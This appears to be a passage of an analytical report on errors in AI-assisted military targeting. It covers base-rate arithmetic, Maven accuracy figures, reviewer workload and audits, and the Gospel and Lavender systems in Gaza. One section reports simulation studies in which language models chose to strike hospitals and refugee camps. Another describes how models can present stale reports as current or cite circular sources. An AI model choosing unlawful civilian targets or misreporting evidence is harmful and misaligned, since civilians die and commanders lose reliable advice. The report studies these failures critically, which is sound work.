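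His suggestion would help expose a bad method, but a currency error needs a different check. A reviewer has to know the date of the evidence for each claim in the file, compare the claim with a recent image, and ask people who know the place. In Belgrade, recent images alone would not have been enough, since the embassy had no flags or markings visible from above. A phone call to an American diplomat who had been there would have worked better.

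Language models are well suited to part of this job. A model searching all the government's reports for mentions of the Chinese embassy might well have found the overlooked address from 1997. Computer vision can check every site on a list for added walls or entrances, including sites no reviewer has thought to question. But Albergotti writes that the military has designed AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, so it has put less AI work into fixed sites that analysts identified years ago.

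A language model can also make old information look new. If it reads a ten-year-old report that the navy stored missiles in the warehouse, it might write "the navy stores missiles there" with no date, or invent a detail such as a recent delivery. It might also cite three reports as agreeing when all three copied the same database entry, which is the same circular check as in the Belgrade case. The reviewer therefore has to open the original documents, note their dates and find out where each one got its information, rather than ask the model whether its summary is correct.

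### Surroundings

On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. The attack killed some 200 to 300 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Means and Methods of Attack*.

The bunker was a lawful target, according to the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992). Iraq had built it as an air-raid shelter in the 1980s and later turned it into a military command centre, with camouflage, barbed wire and armed guards. At night the authorities let in selected civilians, apparently the families of officers who worked there, who sheltered on the level above the command centre. The Pentagon maintains that the attackers did not know civilians were inside.

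Amiriyah was a surroundings error if the American account is correct. Iraq called the building a civilian shelter, and if it had no military use, the attack was an identity error instead. Ten years later, RFE/RL published a former local resident's account that supported the American version, but he was a single anonymous witness. The attack was also partly a currency error, because the Pentagon knew the building had been a shelter but treated that use as over, while people were still sheltering there every night.

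Middle East Watch, then the Human Rights Watch division for the region, made this its main objection. The Pentagon knew the building's history and should have expected that civilians might return, but it never disclosed what it had done to find out whether they had. It also had not warned civilians that it now regarded the shelter as a target. Bombing a bridge at night spares the people who cross it by day because they have gone home or to a shelter, so night was the worst time to bomb a shelter.

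This kind of error was also common in Yugoslavia. Hamre counted 30 cases of unintended damage in the 1999 campaign. In ten of them, the strike hit its intended target but also killed civilians. In one of those ten, a passenger train reached a railway bridge just as the bomb did. In three other cases, people identified the wrong target. Two more were mechanical failures, and one was the embassy strike. Investigators had yet to explain the other 14, so surroundings errors made up at least a third of the total.

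The Kabul strike belongs partly in this category. Even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, the strike cell would have missed the children. The team reported two adult men and believed the area was otherwise clear. When they reviewed the footage, they found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Said told reporters that a careful study of the video showed evidence of a child two minutes before launch. One witness told investigators that the civilians "were masked in the courtyard", according to documents cited in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

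Two minutes would have been enough to abort if someone had been watching only for people near the car. Software can watch for them continuously and alert the crew to a small moving figure while they concentrate on the vehicle. It could also count the people entering a bunker every night for a month, which few analysts would have time to do.

A crew may wrongly take "no people detected" to mean that no people are present. A camera cannot see through a concrete roof, and a wall or tree can hide a child from a drone. Software that estimates how many people are in a building from typical routines could also have been wrong about Amiriyah, by assuming the families were at home in bed. A reviewer needs to know which parts of the site the sensors could see, and at what hours. If the building used to be a shelter, someone should watch the doors after dark before anyone approves a night strike.

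## Published accuracy figures and what they imply at high volume

Estimating how often a strike cell mistakes one white car for another requires the rate of mistakes per target nomination, which the Kabul strike alone can't provide. The few published rates for AI targeting are nearly all called "accuracy", but they measure quite different things.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Suppose software searches satellite images of a region with 100,000 buildings, 500 of which have a military use. All the numbers in this example are invented. The base rate is the share of examined buildings that are real targets, here 0.5 percent. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. With a recall of 90 percent, it flags 450 military buildings and misses 50.

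If the system also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,500 civilian buildings, it adds 995 false alarms to the list. The list then contains 1,445 buildings, more than two-thirds of them civilian. Its precision, the share of flagged buildings that are actually military, is 450 out of 1,445, or 31 percent.

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

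Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces more false flags than true ones, because the region has 199 civilian buildings for every military one.

The software labels 98,955 of the 100,000 buildings correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. Nearly all of those are civilian buildings that it did not flag, and software that never flagged anything would be 99.5 percent accurate.

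Precision also depends on which area staff search. If they search only the 5,000 buildings around known bases, and 400 of those are military, the same software flags 360 military buildings and 46 civilian ones, and precision rises to 89 percent. That is probably too optimistic, since a civilian building next to a base often looks like part of it. If the false-alarm rate there is 5 percent, precision drops to 61 percent.

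Staff can also make the software stricter, which gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Which error is worse depends on what they are using it to find, because a false alarm about a target can get a civilian killed, and so can a failure to detect a civilian. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes an analyst who noticed a shepherd walking into view just as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him, but when the team ran Maven on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. When using the software to detect civilians, a crew should accept many false warnings, even though they cause some delay.

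### Sixty percent against 84

According to the best-known figures for Maven, it recognised objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts managed 84 percent. Bloomberg published the figures in 2024, and other outlets have repeated them since. In 2026 Military Times attributed them to Pentagon data and reported them in the present tense, although the tests behind them are at least two years old.

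Accounts of what was tested differ slightly. According to a 2024 news report carried by Nordot, the task was to identify a tank in various types of imagery, and Maven's score fell to 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item, refers to objects in general and identifies the humans as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

Neither account defines "correctly". If the testers showed the software pictures of tanks and counted how many it recognised, 60 percent is recall, and the number of tractors it would have called tanks is unknown. If they counted how many of the objects it flagged as tanks really were tanks, 60 percent is precision, and the number of tanks it missed is unknown. "Identify a tank 84% of the time" sounds more like recall. Neither account gives the number of images, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

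Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 84 percent figure. The team also objected that the comparison was unfair, because software can search far more territory than people can and then pass what it finds to a person for checking.

Software with lower recall than human analysts can still find more tanks, because it can search more images. Suppose 100 tanks are scattered evenly across a large set of images, and the analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images. With a recall of 84 percent, they find about eight tanks. Software with a recall of 60 percent that searches every image finds 60. Whether the software helps then depends on how many false detections it adds to those 60, which readers can't tell from the published score.

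Early accounts of Project Maven's software differ widely on its accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after its combat trials began. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early software's detections in Somalia were wrong. These figures can both be true, because they may measure different things. If the software finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also flags 90 rocks and bushes, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 47 percent. The 80 percent figure may also have been too high, given that the operators in Somalia disconnected the software.

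Scores fell when US forces used the algorithms somewhere new. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. The scores recovered, but this took time. A force that wants to strike 1,000 targets on its first day won't have that time unless it has already collected the right images.

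One figure from Ukraine is more useful than the percentages because it measures false alarms directly. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived there, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 potential targets to the Ukrainians on its record day. Even if all 267 were genuine and came from that one area, they would have made up under 3 percent of the detections. Analysts or further software must have been discarding nearly everything Maven detected.

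No comparable newer score for Maven's recognition software seems to be public. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera. Manson also says in a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that automatic target recognition has not worked well aboard the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing.

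Breaking Defense (2026) reports a much higher figure from an Air Force experiment, in which 97 percent of one AI tool's proposed plans were "viable and tactically valid". The tool proposed courses of action, though, rather than recognising objects. Its developers had also prepared the briefing package by hand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the narrative parts into a form the algorithm could use. Staff in a real operation may not have that done for them.

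Computer vision has improved since 2024, so the 60 percent figure probably understates how accurate current models are on familiar terrain. This is a guess, because many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, as the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, has pointed out. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar terrain is more likely to have persisted, because it came from gaps in the training images, and new gaps appear with each new war.

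### From a recognised object to an approved strike

The 60 percent figure comes from tests of the labels that Maven's automatic target recognition software assigns to objects in images. It doesn't mean that 40 percent of Maven's strikes hit the wrong thing. CSIS distinguishes this software from Maven Smart System, the platform that takes in those labels along with many other feeds. People still have to check each label and approve any strike.

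Analysts' checks can greatly change the share of nominations that are wrong, even when the detector is equally poor. Of the 1,445 buildings flagged in the invented region, 450 are military and 995 are civilian. If analysts keep all the military buildings and reject 98 percent of the civilian ones, about 20 civilian buildings stay on the list, and roughly 4 percent of the nominations are wrong. If they reject only 90 percent, about 100 stay on, and 18 percent are wrong.

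A strike can also go wrong when the object is identified correctly, as in Kabul, where the car was in fact a white Corolla. And if analysts put a building on a target list years ago, a detector may never have analyzed it.

The error rate of approved strikes could be far lower than the detector's, or higher for some kinds of target. There seems to be no public figure for the strikes' error rate in Iran or in any other campaign that used Maven.

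### Language models choosing targets in simulations

Language models do a different job from detectors. Manson told Bateman that language models in Iran were not finding targets through computer vision. If staff ask a language model which targets to strike, its preferences matter, and researchers have begun testing those preferences in simulated wars.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three language models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each simulation, a single model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, including sending messages, cyber operations and air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power plants, and five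 on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

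The intervals are wide because 30 runs is a small sample. For civilian strikes per run, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant after Drinkall corrected for multiple comparisons. The region made no detectable difference to civilian strikes. The three models were too close to tell apart on dual-use strikes.

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns could take 252 actions in a run, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes per run were only about 1.4 percent of the possible total. The strikes were also concentrated in certain runs, with all three models averaging around five in the runs that had any. Most of Gemini's runs had none and a few had several, so someone who tried it once or twice would probably have seen no civilian strikes.

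Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real incidents. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the last five. This increase matters if staff keep one assistant running through a long operation.

Drinkall acknowledges the study's limits. Half the options given to the models were strikes, which may have pushed them towards violence. The study had no human comparison group, its casualty values are rough, and a model adapted for military use might behave differently. The models tested are also old now.

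The results are hard to apply to Maven mainly because the menu named the targets, so a model that picked the hospital was picking something labeled as a hospital. The study therefore measured whether models would select targets identified as civilian. It does not estimate how often a language model would misidentify a target, the kind of mistake that led to the Kabul and Belgrade strikes. The results are still a good reason not to rely on a model alone to weed out unlawful targets.

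*WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 military scenarios and scored whether their decisions complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model built to run on local devices, scored 31.0 percent. Even the best models sometimes misjudged proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage, when a scenario had several competing objectives. Decision quality fell sharply in cities and mountains, and where one side was much stronger than the other. A good part of an American war with Iran would involve those conditions.

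In *WARBENCH*, how often a model refused had no relation to how well it complied with the law when it did answer. None of the models refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence there was just as severe as in other regions. These results support Drinkall's doubt about some earlier work, which had treated a model's refusal of an unlawful order as a sign that it would follow the law. Drinkall doubted that this was enough because real targeting decisions are often less clear-cut than an openly illegal order. An officer who sees an assistant turn down a few requests therefore shouldn't conclude that the rest of its advice is lawful.

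A score of 92 percent doesn't mean that 8 percent of the model's real nominations would be illegal. Researchers write test scenarios to be difficult, and a typical day's nominations probably include many easier cases. Neither study included the analysts, lawyers and commanders who would review the model's advice.

### Wrong strikes at 1,000 and 5,000 a day

If a force strikes every nomination that survives its check, then:

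wrong strikes = nominations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that the check misses

Manson gave GZERO Media daily totals for Maven of 1,000 nominations before language models and 5,000 after. The error and catch rates in this example are invented. If 2 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones, they stop 16 of 20 and the force carries out four wrong strikes. If 2 percent of 5,000 are wrong and reviewers catch only half of the wrong ones, they stop 50 of 100 and the force carries out 50 wrong strikes.

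Higher volume explains only part of the increase. If the reviewers had still caught 80 percent of the errors, there would have been 20 wrong strikes instead of 50. Weaker checking accounts for the other 30.

The catch rate might well fall as volume rises, because reviewers have less time for each target. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock have a combined 14,400 minutes a day, which is 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 nominations and 2.9 minutes at 5,000. In 14 minutes a reviewer can open a recent image and read the source of a database entry, but in three they can perhaps do only one of those. The shorter time limits what they can check even if the pressure doesn't impair their judgement.

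The 2 percent might not hold either. Staff presumably nominate the best-supported targets first, so going from 1,000 to 5,000 would mean adding targets with weaker evidence. If 4 percent of the 5,000 were wrong and reviewers caught half of those, there would be 100 wrong strikes.

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that a total of wrong strikes leaves out how many were right. Suppose an older, slower process produced 100 nominations a day, with 5 percent wrong and 80 percent of those caught. That would give one wrong strike a day, or 1 percent of nominations. The faster process, with 1,000 nominations, gives four wrong strikes, or 0.4 percent. If the force would have hit 1,000 targets a day without the software, it is much better off with the more accurate system. But if it can hit 1,000 only because of the software, three more places a day are hit by mistake, even though each strike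 is less likely to be wrong.

Making the software stricter would send fewer wrong nominations to the reviewers, but research on face recognition suggests that the remaining errors may be harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested how well people catch false matches by commercial algorithms. Even untrained reviewers caught enough to reduce the errors significantly. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the ones that remained were harder for people to spot, which makes sense because a strict setting removes the easy mistakes first and leaves the lookalikes.

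With invented numbers again, suppose a stricter setting halves the share of wrong nominations from 2 percent to 1 percent, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80 to 50 percent because the remaining errors are subtler. Out of 1,000 nominations, five wrong strikes get through instead of four, even though the software makes fewer errors. Whether this happens in targeting is unknown, and comparing two faces, as people did in the study, is not much like judging the use of a building. The study also found that people's ability to catch errors varied between algorithms with similar error rates. An army that tests only the software could therefore pick the algorithm whose mistakes its analysts are worst at noticing.

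### Two checks that read the same record

Adding a second check seems like an easy way to reduce the number of wrong strikes. If each of two reviewers catches 80 percent of wrong nominations, and their misses are unrelated, 4 percent (20 percent of 20 percent) get past both. Out of 20 wrong nominations, that is an average of 0.8.

The calculation fails when both reviewers rely on the same faulty record, as happened in Belgrade. If the database still lists the warehouse in the port town as a missile store, both can confirm the target without learning anything about the warehouse.

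The share of wrong nominations that pass both reviewers is the share the first reviewer misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. The second figure is 20 percent if the reviewers' errors are unrelated, but 100 percent if both read the same false entry in the same way. In that case, four of the 20 wrong nominations get through, the same number as with one reviewer.

Real cases usually involve a mix of errors that every reviewer misses and errors that each reviewer has a chance of catching. Suppose that five of the 20 wrong nominations come from outdated entries that every reviewer trusts, and the other 15 come from misread images, of which each reviewer independently catches 80 percent. Two reviewers would miss all five outdated entries and an average of 0.6 misread images, for a total of 5.6 errors. A third reviewer would reduce the total only to 5.1. Fresh evidence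 about each site could prevent more errors than any number of extra reviewers reading the database.

Two detection programs trained on the same desert images are likely to fail on the same snowy field, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Agreement between a radar image and a photograph is stronger evidence, because snow and camouflage affect them differently.

### What a sample of 300 can establish

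A force doesn't have to invent the share of its nominations that are wrong. It can pick approved nominations at random, investigate each one thoroughly, and count the mistakes. Suppose it investigates 300 and finds that 30 are wrong. That is 10 percent, the error rate reported for Israel's Lavender system. The usual 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) = 0.034

The true rate is likely between roughly 7 and 13 percent, or about 70 to 130 wrong nominations a day at a volume of 1,000. This estimate is precise enough for a commander to see that something is seriously wrong, but not to judge whether a software update that moved the measured rate from 10 to 9 percent helped. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many investigations, or 1,200.

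Small error rates are harder to estimate precisely. If six of the 300 sampled nominations are wrong, the estimate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. If none are wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 50 wrong nominations a day out of 5,000.

These margins account only for sampling error. They are valid only if investigators can discover the truth about each target, which they can't do by rereading the folder that led to its approval, and if mistakes occur independently. If one bad database entry spoils 20 nominations at the same base, or mistakes cluster as they did in Drinkall's simulations, the real uncertainty is larger.

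An average for the whole sample does not apply to every kind of target. If only 20 of the 300 nominations were in dense cities and two of those were wrong, the measured error rate in cities would also be 10 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

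## When human approval counts as verification

A reviewer who catches 80 percent of wrong nominations and one who catches none can hold the same post and give the same approval. Public assurances mostly concern whether a human gives that approval. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot", in remarks included in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*. Six months later, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington had warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. Cooper's assurance that humans decide does not address the critics' concern about whether those people can tell a good nomination from a bad one.

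Approval means authorising a strike. An officer approves a strike on a warehouse in a port town when she clicks "accept", whether or not she has read anything about the target. She reviews the target if she first looks at what the system displays, such as the photograph, label and confidence score. A review can expose an obvious error, such as a coordinate in the middle of the harbour. Verification is a check that can find an error and stop the strike. To verify the target, she might get last week's satellite image, ask someone who knows the port what the building is for, and remove it from the target list if it is used to store fishing nets.

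### Five conditions for a real check

Whether a check counts as verification depends on how much time the reviewer has, whether she has information that did not come from the system, how competent she is, how free she is to refuse, and whether anyone records refusals. Each of these criteria faces a serious objection.

The reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence that could prove the nomination wrong. That may take a few seconds for a tank in a field and more than an hour for an office building. Soldiers reply that the enemy does not wait, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who defended relying on AI in Gaza: "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." ("Incriminate" is the Israeli army's term for establishing that someone is a legitimate target.) This argument is good when an enemy crew is about to fire a rocket, but much weaker when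 the army plans to bomb a man in his home, because staff can establish who he is days before he gets there.

She also needs information that could be right when the system is wrong. It only has to be free of the particular mistake in question. Requiring an entirely separate source could block some lawful strikes, because almost everything an army knows may pass through the same pool of surveillance data, and there may be no second source on a junior fighter. If the danger is that a phone has changed hands, an analyst can compare the voice on it today with an old recording of the suspect, even though both come from the same wiretaps. If no such check is possible, the commander should at least know that the nomination rests on a single unconfirmed source.

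A competent reviewer knows what civilian life in the area looks like and how the software tends to fail. She does not have to score people better than the software does, because she can add what it has no data on, such as that a civil defence worker may phone Hamas officials because they run the government he works for. B., a senior officer quoted by Abraham, said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about grief, and a reviewer who overrules nominations at random will make the results worse. But people in the same grief also chose how high a score someone needed before the army could attack him, and the software's calculation does not correct that choice.

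A reviewer must be able to refuse without being punished. But armies depend on obedience, and a reviewer who faces no consequences for refusing may refuse whenever she is unsure, which leaves rocket crews free to keep firing. One answer is for a refusal to stop the strike and send the nomination back for more evidence, or up to a commander who can overrule the reviewer in writing, under his own name. The force will lose some genuine targets this way, but a more senior person must make the doubtful decisions and answer for them.

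Finally, someone has to record what reviewers reject and why. Rejection rates alone can mislead, because a reviewer can reject a few easy cases to look diligent, and a low rate may simply mean that the software is good. A force can test reviewers more directly by planting nominations it knows to be false, with a block that keeps them from reaching a pilot. A reviewer who approves the planted nominations is not verifying nominations, whatever her overall rejection rate.

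### The Gospel

The best-documented test of these conditions is Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli forces used a system called the Gospel (Habsora) to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, including the homes of suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The army had announced on 2 November that the system used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

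Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army's AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day in the May 2021 fighting, whereas in the past the army had at times produced 50 a year. But 50 a year cannot have been its wartime pace, because Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 51 days in 2014, five years before the centre opened.

A source who worked in the centre told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically and followed a checklist, with "no time to delve deep into the target". He said their superiors judged them by the number of targets they generated. This worked against any freedom to refuse a target, since every rejection would lower their count. A former intelligence officer said a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

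The Gospel also seems to have had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence on places they had ruled out, according to an after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank. Software that learns only from accepted targets has few examples of the innocent buildings that resemble them.

### How Lavender scored people

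Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They described Lavender, a system that nominated people as targets.

Developers gave the software data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics those members shared and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes the method as supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled.

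The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) notes that the officers did not disclose which kinds of data were fed into Lavender. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that built Lavender, lists features that could raise a person's score, without naming the system. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. If Lavender used those features, the war itself would have pushed scores up, because civilians who fled their homes and lost their phones would have increasingly looked like militants.

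A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team had applied the label "Hamas operative" loosely in the training data, including to civil defence workers. The software would then treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had classified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

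The number of people on the list by mistake could be quite different from 3,700, which is 10 percent of 37,000, mainly because the threshold changed. On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 15,000 people are above the threshold on the day of the test. Of the 10,000 with the highest scores, 96 percent are militants, and of the 5,000 closest to the threshold, 78 percent are. Overall, 90 percent are militants, so the list contains 1,500 mistakes. The army then lowers the threshold without changing the software, which adds 10,000 people, of whom 60 percent are militants. The list now contains 5,500 mistakes, and its precision has fallen to 78 percent.

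Prewar estimates of Hamas's strength also suggest that the 90 percent figure is too high for the longest list. At that rate, about 33,300 of the 37,000 people on it would have been militants. According to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but Lavender would then have had to find nearly every member of both groups, including junior members whom Israel had not been tracking.

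It is also unclear what the staff who checked the sample counted as a correct identification. Abraham writes in one place that they tested for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10 percent who were wrongly identified were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a traffic policeman could pass a test of affiliation and still be wrongly identified as a member of the military wing.

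### What officers checked in 20 seconds

The sources said the army required only one check before bombing a junior suspect, which was that the person was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list meant there had been a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer could have cleared all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

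B. slightly understates the check's value. Listening to the voice gave him information that Lavender's score did not, and could reveal that a militant's wife now had his phone. But by his own account, most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check could not catch any of these.

Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. On several occasions it authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. B. said the limit for junior militants was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again.

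Fixed limits save time partly because an officer no longer has to find out who a man is and what he does in order to weigh his importance against the deaths of a family. If the limit is 15 for anyone on the list, the officer only has to count the expected deaths. Even that count was unreliable, since they often could not tell who was at home, according to B.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. The military said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international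 law and the military's directives. It also said that staff assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, and that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

The army and the officers agree that the army held a large database about suspected militants, that analysts used it in choosing targets, and that it did not lead to a strike without human involvement. The army also regards any member of Hamas's armed wing as a lawful target, which is consistent with the officers' claim that it targeted junior fighters. The two sides disagree about whether software scored people, whether analysts examined each name, and whether there were fixed limits on civilian deaths.

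Some evidence about the scoring does not depend on anonymous sources. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained the footage. The lecture concerned the 2021 fighting, so it cannot establish how the army used Lavender two years later, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army has no system that tries to predict who is a terrorist.

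The figures are less well supported. Four of the six officers gave the number 37,000, two gave the limits of 15 and 20, and perhaps only one gave the figure of 20 seconds. The Guardian published the same testimony, but that adds little support because Abraham had shared his six sources' accounts with the paper. The two publications also disagree about who said what. Abraham attributes both the remark about timing himself and the remark that the machine "did it coldly" to B., while the Guardian attributes them to different people.

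Still, six insiders who describe their own part in killing civilians have little obvious reason to invent their accounts, and two of them defended the practice. The military's reply mostly covers what its directives require. Analysts may have been ordered to examine every target independently and have stopped when their superiors shouted for more targets.

Later publications have widened the criticism without settling the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written almost nine months into the war, judged that the tools had been more about speed than accuracy, but said nobody could fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the army was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Wolf's 2025 law article, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with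 AI Decision Support Systems*, still referred to Lavender's "reported deployment". In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained internal documents about software on Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets, and reported that the army had used it extensively in Gaza. This report makes a blanket denial of automated targeting less believable, but the drone software is a different system from Lavender.

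### Applying the conditions

If the officers' account is right, they mainly lacked time and authority, not competence. They could describe in detail how Lavender went wrong, including the passed-on phones and the mislabelled rescue workers, but the army asked them to treat the system's output essentially as an order. Yet one source added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative after seeing that the number of attacks had fallen. Officers of fairly low rank thus had wide freedom to add names but apparently very little freedom to remove them.

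As the military describes it, the review meets the condition of independent information, but the description omits how long each examination took and how many people analysts rejected. If the army published how many people Lavender listed and how many of them analysts rejected, outsiders could judge its claim without learning anything about its sources. A rejection rate near zero would seriously undermine that claim, because the army's own staff had reportedly found one name in ten to be wrong.

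Israeli practice before the war was far stricter, and American practice has different weaknesses.

| Practice | What the reviewer checks | Time | Weak point | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, earlier wars | Evidence of a senior military role, address, presence at home; a legal adviser signs off | Long, no figure given | Feasible only for a few dozen names | Abraham, The Guardian |
| Israel, junior suspects from October 2023, according to officers | Whether the person is male | About 20 seconds | Misses every man marked by mistake | Abraham |
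| Israel, according to the military | Whether the target meets legal definitions, examined independently | Not given | No published results | IDF |
| United States, deliberate targets | Whether anything about the site looks wrong | At some point in the last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers with old information see nothing odd | Albergotti |
| United States, vetting | Whether the intelligence is accurate | Not given | Optional | The Decoder |

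It is unclear how well American practice works for targets that software has just found. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that "when you rely on AI, you're also relying on it to make mistakes". She was discussing the American artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" repeatedly, and whose account sounds much like B.'s.

### Which safeguards would help

A second analyst with separate sources would do the most to protect people like those Lavender marked by mistake. She could compare voices, look for the suspect's other phone numbers, or check drone video to see who is carrying the phone. The officer who said there was no time to incriminate everyone was thinking of how long such checks take, which is a lot of time but not an absurd amount. If each name takes half an hour, checking 37,000 names takes 18,500 hours, or 23 days for 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At three hours per name,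 they need 139 days. The war had already lasted six months when Abraham's report came out, and the army could have started by checking the people it was about to bomb.

A second analyst cannot correct a bad definition of who may be attacked. Wolf separates that legal question from classifying a particular person and then locating him. If the army counts policemen as Hamas operatives, two analysts with good, separate sources will both confirm that a man is a policeman, and he will stay on the list. Lawyers have to settle the definition before anyone trains or runs the software.

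Random audits take much less work, and the army reportedly carried out one. It then used a result of 90 percent as grounds for dropping the other checks, which was a poor use of an audit, because an audit measures errors but doesn't remove them from the names outside the sample. Audits are worthwhile if staff repeat them each time the threshold, the definition or the data changes, and if they sample the people just above the threshold separately. The commander should also decide beforehand what error rate would stop the system's use, because almost any result can seem good enough to someone under pressure to find targets.

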